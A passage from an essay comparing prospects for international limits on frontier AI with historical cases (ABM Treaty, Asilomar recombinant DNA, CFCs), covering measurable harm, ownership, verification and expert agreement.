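Members of the network have also studied the nuclear scientists. An Effective Altruism Forum post about *The emergence of cooperation* describes the strategists Adler studied as similar in many ways to effective altruists, and a commenter had already used his work to draw lessons for military AI. Rani wrote her study with support from the Forethought Foundation, which funded longtermist research. She recommended such meetings to philanthropists. The dialogues between Western and Chinese AI scientists follow the Pugwash pattern.

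Evangelista is cautious about applying that pattern to China, even for nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists had privileged access to their leaders, and he leaves open whether Chinese scientists do. Americans and Chinese also have much more contact than Americans and Soviets did, so a meeting of scientists is less special.

### How AI compares

| | Missile defence | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Frontier AI |
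|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone measure the harm? | No, the case rested on theory | No, nobody found any | Yes, from 1985 | Incidents yes, catastrophe no |
| Who owned the technology? | Two governments | Mostly publicly funded laboratories | A few chemical companies | A few private companies lead |
| Could rivals verify compliance? | Yes, by satellite | Hardly | Yes, from trade records and air samples | Chips partly, software hardly |
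| Did the experts agree? | No, but one side won over the government | Nearly all of those at Asilomar | Increasingly, and broadly by 1988 | No |

AI has nothing like Farman's measurement, a single number that other scientists could check and a newspaper could explain. Capability tests are still too immature to supply one. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal by the researcher Righetti to start with the results that would convince the public and work backwards to design the tests. He suggests a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A clear positive result might help bring about limits on AI, as the discovery of the ozone hole did for CFCs. The nuclear arms and genetics cases suggest that decision-makers will sometimes act on theory alone, at least when they give up little by accepting limits.

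Limits on AI would cost the companies that own it a great deal. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell substitutes. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for revenue, and nobody has a substitute that is equally capable and reliably safe. The geneticists also depended on NIH funding, whereas AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public agency has the same leverage over them. Governments owned the nuclear weapons, and the consent of two leaders was nearly enough to limit them.

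Verification worked well when the forbidden activity left large physical traces. ABM systems needed huge radars, and in 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the violation and dismantled the radar. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it by continuing its biological weapons programme for nearly two decades.

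AI has features of both. Governments can count chips, but a satellite image of a large data centre can't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. To find out, inspectors would probably need access to the building or a way to monitor the chips, and rival governments would have to agree to that first.

Disagreement among experts is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Adler's arms controllers were several factions that shared some ideas, and they competed with strategists who thought a nuclear war could be fought and won. James Watson signed Berg's letter but opposed formal rules at Asilomar. AI experts disagree more deeply, about whether the worst danger even exists. Belfield notes doubts that experts on military AI are united enough to repeat what the ABM group did. AI experts could still agree on incident reports or outside tests, much as people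 with different aims supported the ABM Treaty. A worldwide limit on training would be harder, because governments would have to give up something that many respected researchers say is safe.
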